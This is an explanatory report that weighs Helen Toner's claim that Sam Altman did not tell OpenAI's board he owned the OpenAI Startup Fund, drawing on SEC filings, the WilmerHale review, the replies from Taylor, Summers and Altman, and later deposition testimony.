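# Helen Toner's claim that OpenAI's board was not told Sam Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

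## What Toner said in the interview, and the wider claim it supported

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 until late 2023. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Six months later, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund that carried OpenAI's name and put outside investors' money into young AI companies. She gave this as one example of what she described as his long-running habit of withholding information from the board.

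### The board and the firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise the money that large AI models require. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the nonprofit kept control through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the for-profit business. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of humanity. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, whereas venture investors in an ordinary startup usually take seats and have a say in who runs the company.

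A board like that needs directors who do not profit from the company they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's website said, in passages that Fan and Nguyen quote, that a majority of its directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. It said Altman held none directly either: "His only interest is indirectly through a Y Combinator investment fund". (Y Combinator is the startup incubator that Altman ran before he worked full time at OpenAI.) The word "only" ruled out any other interest, including the Startup Fund if it counted as one.

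On 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, and the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman chaired the board but did not know it was going to meet, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The announcement gave no example of what he had held back.

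That announcement bears on Toner's later claim because it listed D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the independent directors, left Altman out, and said a majority of the board was independent. Those three were a majority of the four remaining directors, but only half of the six-member board of the day before. The earlier board had an independent majority only if someone else also counted as independent. Altman, who had no direct equity, is the most likely candidate, though OpenAI may have reused a sentence written for a different board.

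The explanation did not satisfy the staff. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence. On 22 November, Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that Altman was back and that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, were joining the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

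Toner then said little for six months. In December she told The Wall Street Journal that the firing had been about a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, but she declined to discuss specifics (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The next day a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and Toner was advised to keep quiet during the review. The review closed on 8 March 2024. OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman, and Toner and McCauley replied the same day with a short joint statement. They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable (quoted in Silicon UK, *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors*).

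On 26 May 2024 the two published a longer piece in The Economist. Business Insider reported that they stood by the decision to remove Altman. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, and that their experience there had persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They also objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had kept the report private. The article is the closest thing to a joint account from the directors who fired Altman, but only two of the four signed it. Toner alone made the statement about the fund, two days later.

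### The sentence about the fund

On 28 May, Bilawal Sidhu released the interview as *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show, the technology podcast he hosts for the conference organization TED. Most of it concerns AI policy. Near the start, Toner accused Altman of making the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". She said she could not share every example but gave four, the second of which was the fund. "Sam didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund," she said, although he constantly described himself as an independent director who had "no financial interest in the company".

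That wording rests on a machine-made transcript, but a separate transcript agrees with it except for a stray "you know". The second transcript is an appendix to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that goes through her claims one at a time. The sentence makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Altman owned the fund.
- Altman did not inform the board of this.
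- Altman kept claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman's ownership of the fund is the easiest part of Toner's account to check, and he did control it until 2024. But owning the fund did not necessarily mean he stood to profit from it. The person who controls a venture fund's investments can be different from the people whose money is at stake, and OpenAI says Altman had control without any financial interest.

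Toner's claim is narrower than it first sounds, because she said only that Altman did not inform the directors. She did not say when or how they found out, or whether they could have learned earlier from a colleague, a lawyer or a document. Her statement about ChatGPT a moment earlier was broader. She said "the board was not informed in advance", which means that nobody at the company had told them. She also did not say whether any director had asked Altman about his outside interests, and leaving the fund out of an answer to a direct question would be much worse than failing to bring it up.

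The claim about independence is the hardest to pin down, partly because "independent" can be defined in more than one way. An independent director is usually defined as one with no significant job or financial tie to the organization, which rules out a chief executive. Altman could have qualified only under a looser test, such as holding no equity. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* reports a search that found no public statement in which Altman said he had "no financial interest". The nearest was an exchange at a US Senate hearing, where a senator remarked that Altman must make a lot of money and he replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". Equity is only one kind of financial interest. The essay also notes that Toner may have meant things Altman said to the directors in private. In that case the evidence would be in minutes,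 messages and the directors' memories, and she produced none of it in the interview.

The argument also has a gap, because "the company" in Toner's sentence is OpenAI, while the fund invested in other companies. Owning the fund would give Altman a financial interest in OpenAI only indirectly, if the fund paid him and its startups prospered along with OpenAI. Even if it paid him nothing, the fund could have compromised his independence, since he could have used his position at OpenAI to favor companies it had backed. Fan and Nguyen single out this dual role as the most troubling feature of the arrangement. The fund might therefore undermine his claim to be independent without undermining his claim to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

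### The other examples

Toner's first example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about on Twitter. At the time OpenAI expected little from the product. The underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022, and The Atlantic reported that employees who knew of the launch ran a betting pool on how many people would use it, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch either. The episode shows that the board was not kept informed, but it would be misconduct by Altman only if he broke some rule or expectation, and Toner did not mention one.

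Her third example was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. For a board whose mission was safe AGI, this is arguably the most serious of her examples, but it is also the least specific, because Toner named no process, date or document.

The fourth example concerned Toner's own seat on the board. In October 2023 she had co-written a policy paper that seemed to compare OpenAI unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The New York Times had already reported, citing anonymous sources, that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. This is the only one of the four examples in which Toner plainly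 accused Altman of lying about a specific matter, and a lie meant to change who sits on a board directly undermines the board's power to oversee anyone. By Toner's account, though, the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when this happened.

Toner said two executives also told the directors, mostly in October 2023, that they could not trust Altman. They described a toxic atmosphere, using the phrase "psychological abuse", and said that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that feedback would not change him. They sent screenshots and other documentation. She said both had since tried to play down what they told the board.

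Toner also said that managers at Loopt, Altman's first startup, had twice asked its board to fire him, and that Y Combinator had fired him. The Loopt claim came from anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He said it told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI. The essay treats Toner's Y Combinator claim as a plain error. Some of its readers replied that an ultimatum to give up one of two jobs is close to being fired.

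### The argument from a pattern

Toner said Altman could offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for each incident, but that after years of this all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She did not claim that any single incident justified the firing. Altman, as chief executive, was the board's main source of information about the company, so directors who could not rely on him could not oversee it, whatever the truth about each episode. Toner called the situation "completely unworkable".

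This reasoning is respectable. Suppose a given lapse is twice as likely from an executive who habitually withholds things as from one who is honest but careless. One lapse is then weak evidence of habitual withholding. Four unrelated lapses favor that explanation by sixteen to one, or by eight to one if one of them turns out to be innocent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a director could consider each incident minor and still be convinced by all of them together.

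The odds drop to four to one if two of the four incidents are no more likely from a habitual withholder than from a careless executive. And if the directors searched several years of dealings for lapses, they would probably have found four with any busy chief executive, and multiplying the odds would be meaningless. This is partly a concern here, because the attempt to remove Toner, and perhaps some of the executives' complaints, reached people who were already considering dismissal, and people in that frame of mind read ambiguous conduct harshly. But the executives were describing their own dealings with Altman, with documents attached, and a pattern most needs evidence from outside the board's own experience.

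The public list was also selective, which could have made the case look stronger or weaker than it was. Toner gave the examples she felt free to give, and chose the last because newspapers had already covered it widely. The directors may have had stronger cases that she could not discuss and listeners could not weigh. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* addresses this difficulty. It is sympathetic to the idea that a pattern can matter more than a smoking gun, but looks for many solid instances of moderate misconduct and finds much of the evidence ambiguous. The interview left the author slightly more favorable to Altman than before.

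That may be too strict a test of the firing, because a board does not have to prove deceit to replace a chief executive. The four directors no longer believed Altman, which gave them a reason to act even if some of their suspicions were mistaken. But it is a fair test of Toner's sentence about the fund, which makes definite claims about what Altman owned, what he told the directors and what he claimed about himself. At the end of the episode, Sidhu read out a reply from Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, that did not mention the fund. Outsiders could still check part of what Toner said about the fund, unlike her other three examples, because investment funds have to file papers with regulators that name the people who control them.

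## What filings and company statements show about the fund's ownership

Toner was right that Altman owned the fund. Federal securities filings named him as its legal owner, as Axios reported in *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), and OpenAI confirmed it. He gave up control in March 2024, two months before her interview. It is harder to establish whether owning the fund could have made him any money.

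### What owning a venture fund normally brings

A venture fund is usually a partnership. Limited partners supply nearly all of the money but do not choose the investments. A general partner, typically a small company set up only for this purpose, picks the startups, signs the contracts, votes the shares and decides when to sell. Whoever owns the general partner therefore controls money that belongs mostly to other people. Saying that someone "owns" a venture fund means that they have this control, not that the fund's investments belong to them.

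The people who run a fund normally earn money from management fees and carried interest. The limited partners pay an annual management fee, commonly around 2% of the money they have committed, which covers salaries and rent. Carried interest is the general partner's share of any profit, customarily 20%, and is usually paid only after the limited partners have had their own money back. It is the main reason to own a general partner, but under the partnership agreement it can go to employees or another company instead, or be eliminated. These agreements are almost always private.

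A person can own a fund's general partner, and through it control the fund, without any right to the profits. This would be unusual at an ordinary venture firm, but less so at a corporate venture fund, where a company invests its own money in startups, keeps the gains and pays its staff a salary to manage the portfolio. The OpenAI Startup Fund looked like a corporate fund, and Altman once called it one, but OpenAI did not own it or invest in it.

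### The record from 2021 to 2024

OpenAI announced the fund on 26 May 2021 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* (2021) reported that it was a $100 million fund, with money from Microsoft and other partners, and would back a small number of young companies in fields such as healthcare, education and climate change. The fund's management company has been registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 20 December 2021, according to FINTRX's *OPENAI STARTUP FUND MANAGEMENT, LLC*, a profile in a commercial database of investment firms.

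Several people helped run the fund. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI raises $175m in funding to invest in AI start-ups* described Brad Lightcap as OpenAI's chief operating officer and the fund's manager. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, ran its program for new startups and led several of its investments. But Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* reported that Altman raised the money from the outside investors and made investment decisions. He seems to have been more than the nominal owner, although nobody has published an account of who made which decisions.

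In May 2023 the fund filed an updated Form D, the notice that a private fund sends to the SEC when it raises money. According to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a post in a corporate governance newsletter, the fund had raised about $175 million from 14 investors, and the form listed Altman as "Manager of the General Partner". In a short report on the filing, Bloomberg (2023) wrote that OpenAI had closed a larger investment fund than it first planned, and did not mention Altman.

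The fund's ownership reached the press on 15 February 2024, when Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI or its nonprofit parent, legally owned it. Two weeks later, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024), a Bloomberg article that Fortune also ran, reported that his share was above 75%, according to regulatory filings.

Nongaap found Altman's ownership in Form ADV, the disclosure that investment managers file with the SEC. The form reports ownership in bands, and Altman's was the highest, 75% or more, so he may have owned all of the management company. The figure does not cover the fund's $175 million, none of which was Altman's, according to OpenAI.

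A filing dated 29 March 2024 transferred control of the fund to Hathaway, and Altman ceased to be a general partner. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I's *Form D* (2024) shows that the structure was still growing less than two weeks before Axios drew attention to it. The form, filed on 2 February, records a separate partnership under the same name. (An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, is usually a pool of money for a single deal.)

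### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to get started quickly, and that because of the company's structure the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". It added, "We have always intended for this to be temporary." When control passed to Hathaway, OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Quartz that the arrangement had been temporary and had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

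The claim about speed is plausible but poorly supported, because OpenAI did not say what in its structure stood in the way. It was able to create and own companies. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists six under the nonprofit, and the fund is not among them. But placing a fund inside a charity with capped returns would have raised awkward questions about who was entitled to its gains, and lawyers might have needed months to settle them. OpenAI had already announced the fund, which would have added to the pressure to find a shortcut.

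The "temporary" arrangement lasted more than two years. Altman gave up the fund six weeks after Axios reported on it and three weeks after WilmerHale's review closed. OpenAI had told Axios in February that it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that it wanted a new board in place first. The timing is as consistent with that plan as with a reaction to the publicity.

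### Whether Altman stood to profit

The denial of any financial interest matters because such an interest could have been worth far more than Altman's pay from OpenAI. If, for illustration, the fund had the customary terms and all of its growth from $175 million to $325 million was profit, a 20% carried interest on the $150 million gain would be $30 million. OpenAI's tax return shows that the OpenAI companies paid Altman $64,957 in 2023.

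None of this shows that anyone owed Altman $30 million, or anything at all. Gross assets are an estimate of what a fund holds before subtracting its debts. They can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and they also rise when new investors join. Much of a young fund's value is in shares of private companies, priced at what the latest buyers paid, and gains on those shares can disappear before the fund sells them. Above all, the 20% is an assumption. The fund's terms are unpublished and may have given Altman no carried interest.

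OpenAI spokesman Steve Sharpe told Massa and Galpotthawela that Altman had put none of his own money into the fund and would not profit from its gains. His statement rules out future payments as well as past ones. Microsoft and the other outside investors would have agreed to the fund's terms, so they were in a position to know if the statement was false. Altman also gave up control of the fund without any reported payment, which would have been costly if a large share of the profits came with it.

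The handover is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can give up control of a fund and keep a share of its profits. Everything on this point comes from spokespeople for a company that Altman runs. OpenAI could have settled the matter by releasing the relevant page of the partnership agreement, or by saying who was entitled to the carried interest if he was not. The tax return doesn't help, because it covers pay from the nonprofit and its related companies. The fund is not listed among them, so money from it would not have appeared in Altman's total.

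The documents about the fund do not contradict a claim by Altman to have "no financial interest" in OpenAI. There is no evidence that the fund paid him or was ever going to. His separate stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he acknowledged in court in 2026 according to Tech Brew, challenges the claim more directly.

### Whether ownership without profit needed disclosing

OpenAI's defense concerns money, but a board has reasons to care about control even when no money is involved. The former board's main power over Altman was to fire him, and that would not have taken the fund away. For several days in November 2023, Altman was out of OpenAI but still owned a fund that carried its name and held money from its largest investor. Axios asked OpenAI whether he could have kept the fund permanently and whether any contract prevented that, but OpenAI did not answer.

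OpenAI could also affect the fund's returns. Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups*, published in The Information, reported that the company used perks and early access to win places in investment rounds, and that the fund had backed at least 16 companies. Early access to a new model is valuable to a startup whose rivals have to wait for it. Directors might reasonably have wanted different people to decide who got that help and who got the fund's money.

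Microsoft was both an investor in the fund and OpenAI's most important commercial partner. A general partner normally has a duty to look after its investors' money, so Altman had obligations to Microsoft through the fund while he represented OpenAI in its dealings with Microsoft. No evidence has emerged that he let those obligations affect the dealings, but people are normally expected to declare a conflict of interest before it does any harm.

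The argument that Altman's ownership was a formality is that he hid little about the fund. OpenAI launched it at a large public event and put its own name on it, and the company's chief operating officer spoke for the fund in public. Companies sometimes put a new entity in an executive's name to save time and transfer it later. If Altman thought he was holding the fund for OpenAI, with nothing to gain, he may never have considered it a personal holding that he ought to report, in which case his silence would have been a paperwork oversight.

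That is a reasonable defense of his motives, but the ownership still mattered to the board. The arrangement was harmless only if the terms denied him any profit and he would have handed the fund back on leaving OpenAI. Directors who did not know he owned the fund could not check either condition. The public launch may even have made the omission more misleading, since anyone who heard of an "OpenAI Startup Fund" would have assumed that OpenAI owned it.

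OpenAI also had a procedure that might have revealed the ownership. The nonprofit reported in its 2023 tax return, which Altman signed, that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy and required officers and directors to disclose each year any interests that could create conflicts. The secretary sent them an annual reminder. The return does not record what any of them disclosed. It also does not define a conflict, so it is unclear whether the policy covered control of a fund that paid its owner nothing.

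In December 2023, a month after Altman's firing, OpenAI said he was transparent with the board about his investments and followed a process for handling conflicts, according to *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023). This general assurance concerned his other investing. OpenAI may not have had the Startup Fund in mind if it regarded the fund as its own project.

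The Form D that named Altman as manager of the fund's general partner was public six months before the directors fired him, so they could in principle have found out for themselves that he owned the fund. But directors do not usually search SEC records for their chief executive's name, and the filing identified him as a manager without stating that he was the owner. Bloomberg covered the filing when it appeared, and Axios reported who owned the fund nine months later. The filings establish who the owner was, but they are notices to a regulator and contain nothing about what Altman or anyone else at OpenAI told the board.

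## The law firm's review and the replies from Taylor, Summers and Altman

WilmerHale's lawyers could investigate what Altman had told the board by questioning the directors and reading internal documents, which outsiders could not do. But OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, which does not mention the Startup Fund. OpenAI's new directors relied on the review when they answered Toner in May 2024, and their answers did not settle whether her statement about the fund was true.

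### What WilmerHale found

In a message to staff that OpenAI published in November 2023, Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review, but a committee of just Taylor and Summers ran it. Leaving D'Angelo out was sensible because he had voted to fire Altman and was therefore a witness. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), the committee interviewed several law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers had some claim to neutrality, because neither had taken part in the firing and the former directors had asked them to join the board, but they also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

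The review lasted three months. OpenAI said the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the former board's advisers and other witnesses. They looked into problems that people had brought to the former board and others they found themselves. OpenAI did not list these problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fund was one of them.

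Most of the published findings concern why and how the directors fired Altman. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between him and the board led to the firing. The directors thought removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilize OpenAI. They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. If they never asked him why he owned the Startup Fund, they may have missed an innocent explanation.

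WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement, in which the board accused Altman of a lack of candor, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means that the announcement gave the directors' actual reasons, which counts against the theory that they used candor as a pretext. It does not establish that they were right about Altman's candor.

The finding that most favors Altman is that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But the same sentence put the firing within the board's "broad discretion", and boards hardly ever have to dismiss a chief executive. Conduct can fall well short of mandating removal and still be a good reason for it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* takes "mandate" to mean "legally mandate" and could not establish whether the lies Toner alleged would have met that test.

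OpenAI did not disclose why the directors had lost trust in Altman and Brockman, or whether they were right to. Taylor told reporters only that there had been "a significant breakdown in trust" between the former board and the two men, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The omission may be innocent, because law firms often report facts and legal conclusions and leave the client to judge whether a decision was wise.

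OpenAI said in the announcement that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, and three weeks later Altman gave up control of the fund. The lawyers may have brought up the fund and prompted both steps. But OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees that day, and a stricter conflicts policy is a normal part of such a package.

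### Whether a written report exists

Toner and McCauley had complained in The Economist that OpenAI kept the report private, but there may have been no written report. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, reported that the inquiry did not produce one. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who worked on the New Yorker story, contrasted the lack of a written report with WilmerHale's long published reports on the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

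OpenAI's own account fits this. The company said that the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers's committee several times and that the committee had released a summary, but it did not mention a report. Many people assumed there was one anyway, and as late as 2026 PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI had not made the report public.

Without a written report, the public summary is a client's account of what its lawyers told it. According to the forum evaluation, the summary probably contained no literal falsehoods, but the board had probably shaped it to suit its own aims. That seems fair. The evaluation is less convincing where it counts at least five directors who had read the report and concluded that Altman was the right chief executive. There may have been no report to read, and OpenAI described only Taylor and Summers as hearing from the lawyers. The three directors who joined when the review closed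 may have relied on what those two told them.

A court later limited how OpenAI could use the review. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it and Altman, asked a federal judge to keep the findings from the jury. His lawyers argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary, PYMNTS reported. They also objected to selective disclosure of privileged material. (Privilege lets clients keep their lawyers' advice confidential, and an opponent can fairly complain if they publish the helpful parts and withhold the rest.)

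*Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. It barred defense witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. She reasoned that such evidence would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find the review biased or wrong. Her reasoning also applies outside court, because nobody can judge how much weight the conclusions deserve without examining the work behind them.

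### Taylor's statement at the end of the episode

Taylor's statement, which Sidhu read to listeners after the interview, began by expressing disappointment that Toner was continuing to revisit the matter. Toner had said little in public. Fortune (2024) reproduced a post in which she called the episode her "first longform interview since the OpenAI investigation closed". Whether she should have dropped the subject does not affect whether she was right about the fund.

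Taylor then said the review had concluded that the directors did not fire Altman over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This does not rebut Toner's complaint in the interview, which was that Altman had misled the board. Taylor's list does not include statements to the board, and Toner had already said that the firing was about trust and not safety.

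The only item that might cover the fund is "OpenAI's finances", which would ordinarily mean the company's revenue, costs, debts and cash. OpenAI neither owned the fund nor invested in it, so Altman's ownership would not normally be included. A lawyer would be more likely to treat it as a matter of governance or conflicts of interest. The phrase could conceivably cover any money matter connected with OpenAI, including an executive's outside holdings. Even then, the finding would mean only that concern about the fund as a financial matter had not led the directors to fire Altman. He could still have failed to tell them about it.

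Taylor's other main point was that 95% of employees had wanted Altman back. This mattered to whether OpenAI could survive without him, but the employees could not judge what he had told the board, and the press did not report who owned the fund until three months after the firing. In the interview, Toner explained their support by saying that some had a share sale coming up and others feared retaliation. She is probably partly right, but she did not show that these reasons account for support on that scale.

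Taylor left out several findings that OpenAI had published in March. He quoted the summary's list of subjects that had not led to the firing, but not the next sentence, which gave the cause as "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". He also omitted the findings that the November announcement was accurate and that the board had acted within its discretion, both of which would have helped Toner. But he also left out points in Altman's favor, namely the criticism of the former board's haste and the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal.

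Taylor's statement neither confirmed nor denied what Toner had said about the fund. This is weak evidence that she was right, because companies often refuse to discuss particular accusations, including false ones, to avoid further questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out at the time that Taylor had not disputed any of Toner's claims. He thought the reply came close to corroborating them, which overstates the evidence.

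### The Economist reply and Altman's response

Taylor and Summers also wrote to The Economist in reply to Toner and McCauley's article. They did not accept the two women's account of events at OpenAI, and stressed that both women had given the review "ample input". They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. But WilmerHale's published finding was that safety concerns did not cause the decision, which leaves open whether there were any and how serious they were.

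Taylor and Summers also wrote that, in six months of almost daily contact, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". This is first-hand evidence from people who had reason to watch him closely, but it concerns a different board and a different period. An executive who had just lost his job over candor would also be unusually careful with the directors who replaced the ones who fired him. The fund would have been a useful test, because Altman still owned it when Taylor and Summers joined the board, but they did not say whether he told them about it before Axios published its story in February 2024.

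Taylor and Summers responded to Toner's claim about ChatGPT by writing that OpenAI had released it as a research project and had built it on a model that was already more than eight months old. That may excuse the failure to tell the board about the release, but it does not contradict Toner. They offered no similar explanation for the fund.

In an interview on 29 May 2024, the day after the episode came out, Altman said, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." He too addressed the ChatGPT launch, describing it as low-key and saying that he and his colleagues had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing their models. That suggests the directors knew roughly what was coming, but he did not claim to have told them about ChatGPT itself.

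In these replies, neither Altman nor the new directors claimed that he had told the former board about his ownership of the fund. Altman's general disagreement with Toner may or may not extend to the fund. Of everyone who replied to her, he was the best placed to deny her statement, since he would know whether he had told the directors. A sentence such as "I told the board in 2021" would have contradicted her directly. He may have had legal reasons to avoid specifics, and the interviewer's questions may have limited what he had the chance to say.

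### The case for each side

The new board's best argument is that it had access to the evidence and kept Altman. Its lawyers heard from both sides, including Toner. If the lawyers had uncovered serious deceit, Taylor and Summers would have risked their own reputations by endorsing him. Taylor also said the decision was unanimous. If he meant the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. Toner published no minutes, emails or notes to support her account, and she wrongly said that Y Combinator had fired Altman.

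This is a good argument against the view that Altman's conduct plainly required his removal. It is a much weaker answer to the claim about the fund, because directors can believe that a chief executive failed to disclose something and still keep him. These directors had strong reasons to keep Altman, since nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), had openly backed him. They may have decided that an undisclosed fund was a minor lapse they could correct by transferring it.

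The former directors could point out that the published summary is compatible with Toner's account. WilmerHale found that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, as they had said from the start. The review's defenders also ask the public to accept conclusions it cannot check, in a summary the committee itself released. If Toner was wrong about the fund, the new board could easily have corrected her, since it had access to the lawyers and the company's records. A single dated email telling the directors that Altman owned the fund would have been enough.

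But the findings are equally compatible with the directors losing confidence in Altman through misunderstandings and then mistaking an administrative shortcut for bad faith. Toner may have been silent about documents because former directors usually owe a duty of confidentiality and may not be free to publish board papers. Neither side's failure to produce records proves much, although OpenAI was freer than Toner to release them.

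### How outside commentators judged the claim in 2024

The forum evaluation, based on the public evidence available in mid-2024, accepted that Altman had not told the board about the fund and considered how much that mattered. The omission could have been a mistake or, less charitably, part of a habit of withholding information, whether through negligence or by design. The evaluation concluded "Overall: shrug", given that there was no public statement from Altman to hold against him and that OpenAI denied he stood to profit.

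Mowshowitz took the omission more seriously and said that hiding the ownership from a board was "potentially a huge deal", but he thought Altman's alleged lies to other directors about Toner's seat were far worse. Earlier that year, in *OpenAI the board expands*, he had looked at whom the new board was likely to support and counted Altman's own seat as "one very solid vote for Sam Altman".

The two commentators largely assumed that Altman had left his board uninformed about the fund, relying on Toner's word and the absence of a denial. They disagreed mainly about how bad it is for a chief executive to do that. The forum author guessed that internal emails would clearly support or contradict OpenAI's explanation of why Altman held the fund. Such emails could also show who on the board knew about it, but as of mid-2024 neither side had released any.

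## What reporting and sworn testimony added

In a 2025 deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Toner testified that there were emails about who owned the fund. She said the directors learned that Altman owned it only after outsiders raised questions about it with one of them. This supports her statement on the podcast that Altman had not told them. Her testimony also adds that the directors found out before they fired him, which she did not mention on the podcast.

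### How the directors found out

In March 2024, two months before Toner's interview, The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Nongaap, cited unnamed sources who said that some directors "grew concerned" that the fund was escaping the oversight of OpenAI's nonprofit. Toner therefore did not invent the issue for the podcast, though she or another former director may have been a source for the article.

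According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, a director heard people discussing the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. The board asked about it and learned over the following months that Altman owned it. Executives first told the directors that he owned it for a tax reason, and later that this had been the fastest way to set up the fund and was only temporary. Hagey did not name the director.

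Toner testified about the fund in a deposition, parts of which the court unsealed in January 2026 along with thousands of pages of other evidence (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Heath quotes that testimony in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a version of the same article published by The Verge. Toner said that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. Afterwards he emailed the board, including Altman and perhaps a couple of other executives. From the replies, the directors learned that Altman was, "as I understand it, the owner of the fund".

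D'Angelo had set out to learn whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's own investors, not to investigate Altman. OpenAI was giving engineering help to the fund's startups, and if the startups prospered, the gains might go to the fund's investors instead of OpenAI's. The directors discovered who owned the fund while they were looking into this.

D'Angelo had a recent reason to think about conflicts of interest. Toner testified that Altman had emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's own conflict had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner believed Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo, who had begun to supervise them more actively.

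By then the board had spent months discussing which outside involvements were acceptable for a director. It had settled on a narrow rule against close ties to any company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Owning the Startup Fund would not have broken that rule, but Altman had an obvious opportunity to mention the fund during those discussions. If Hagey has the date right, the directors still did not know he owned it when the discussions ended. That makes his silence harder to excuse as forgotten paperwork, unless he did not think of the fund as his.

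Toner could testify from her own knowledge about the emails and what she had known. She was not at the dinner. She joined the board in September 2021, four months after OpenAI announced the fund, so she cannot say what Altman told the directors that spring. But D'Angelo had been a director since 2018, and he probably would not have needed to ask about the arrangement if Altman had explained it to the board at the start. Brockman, who was a director and OpenAI's president, may have known all along.

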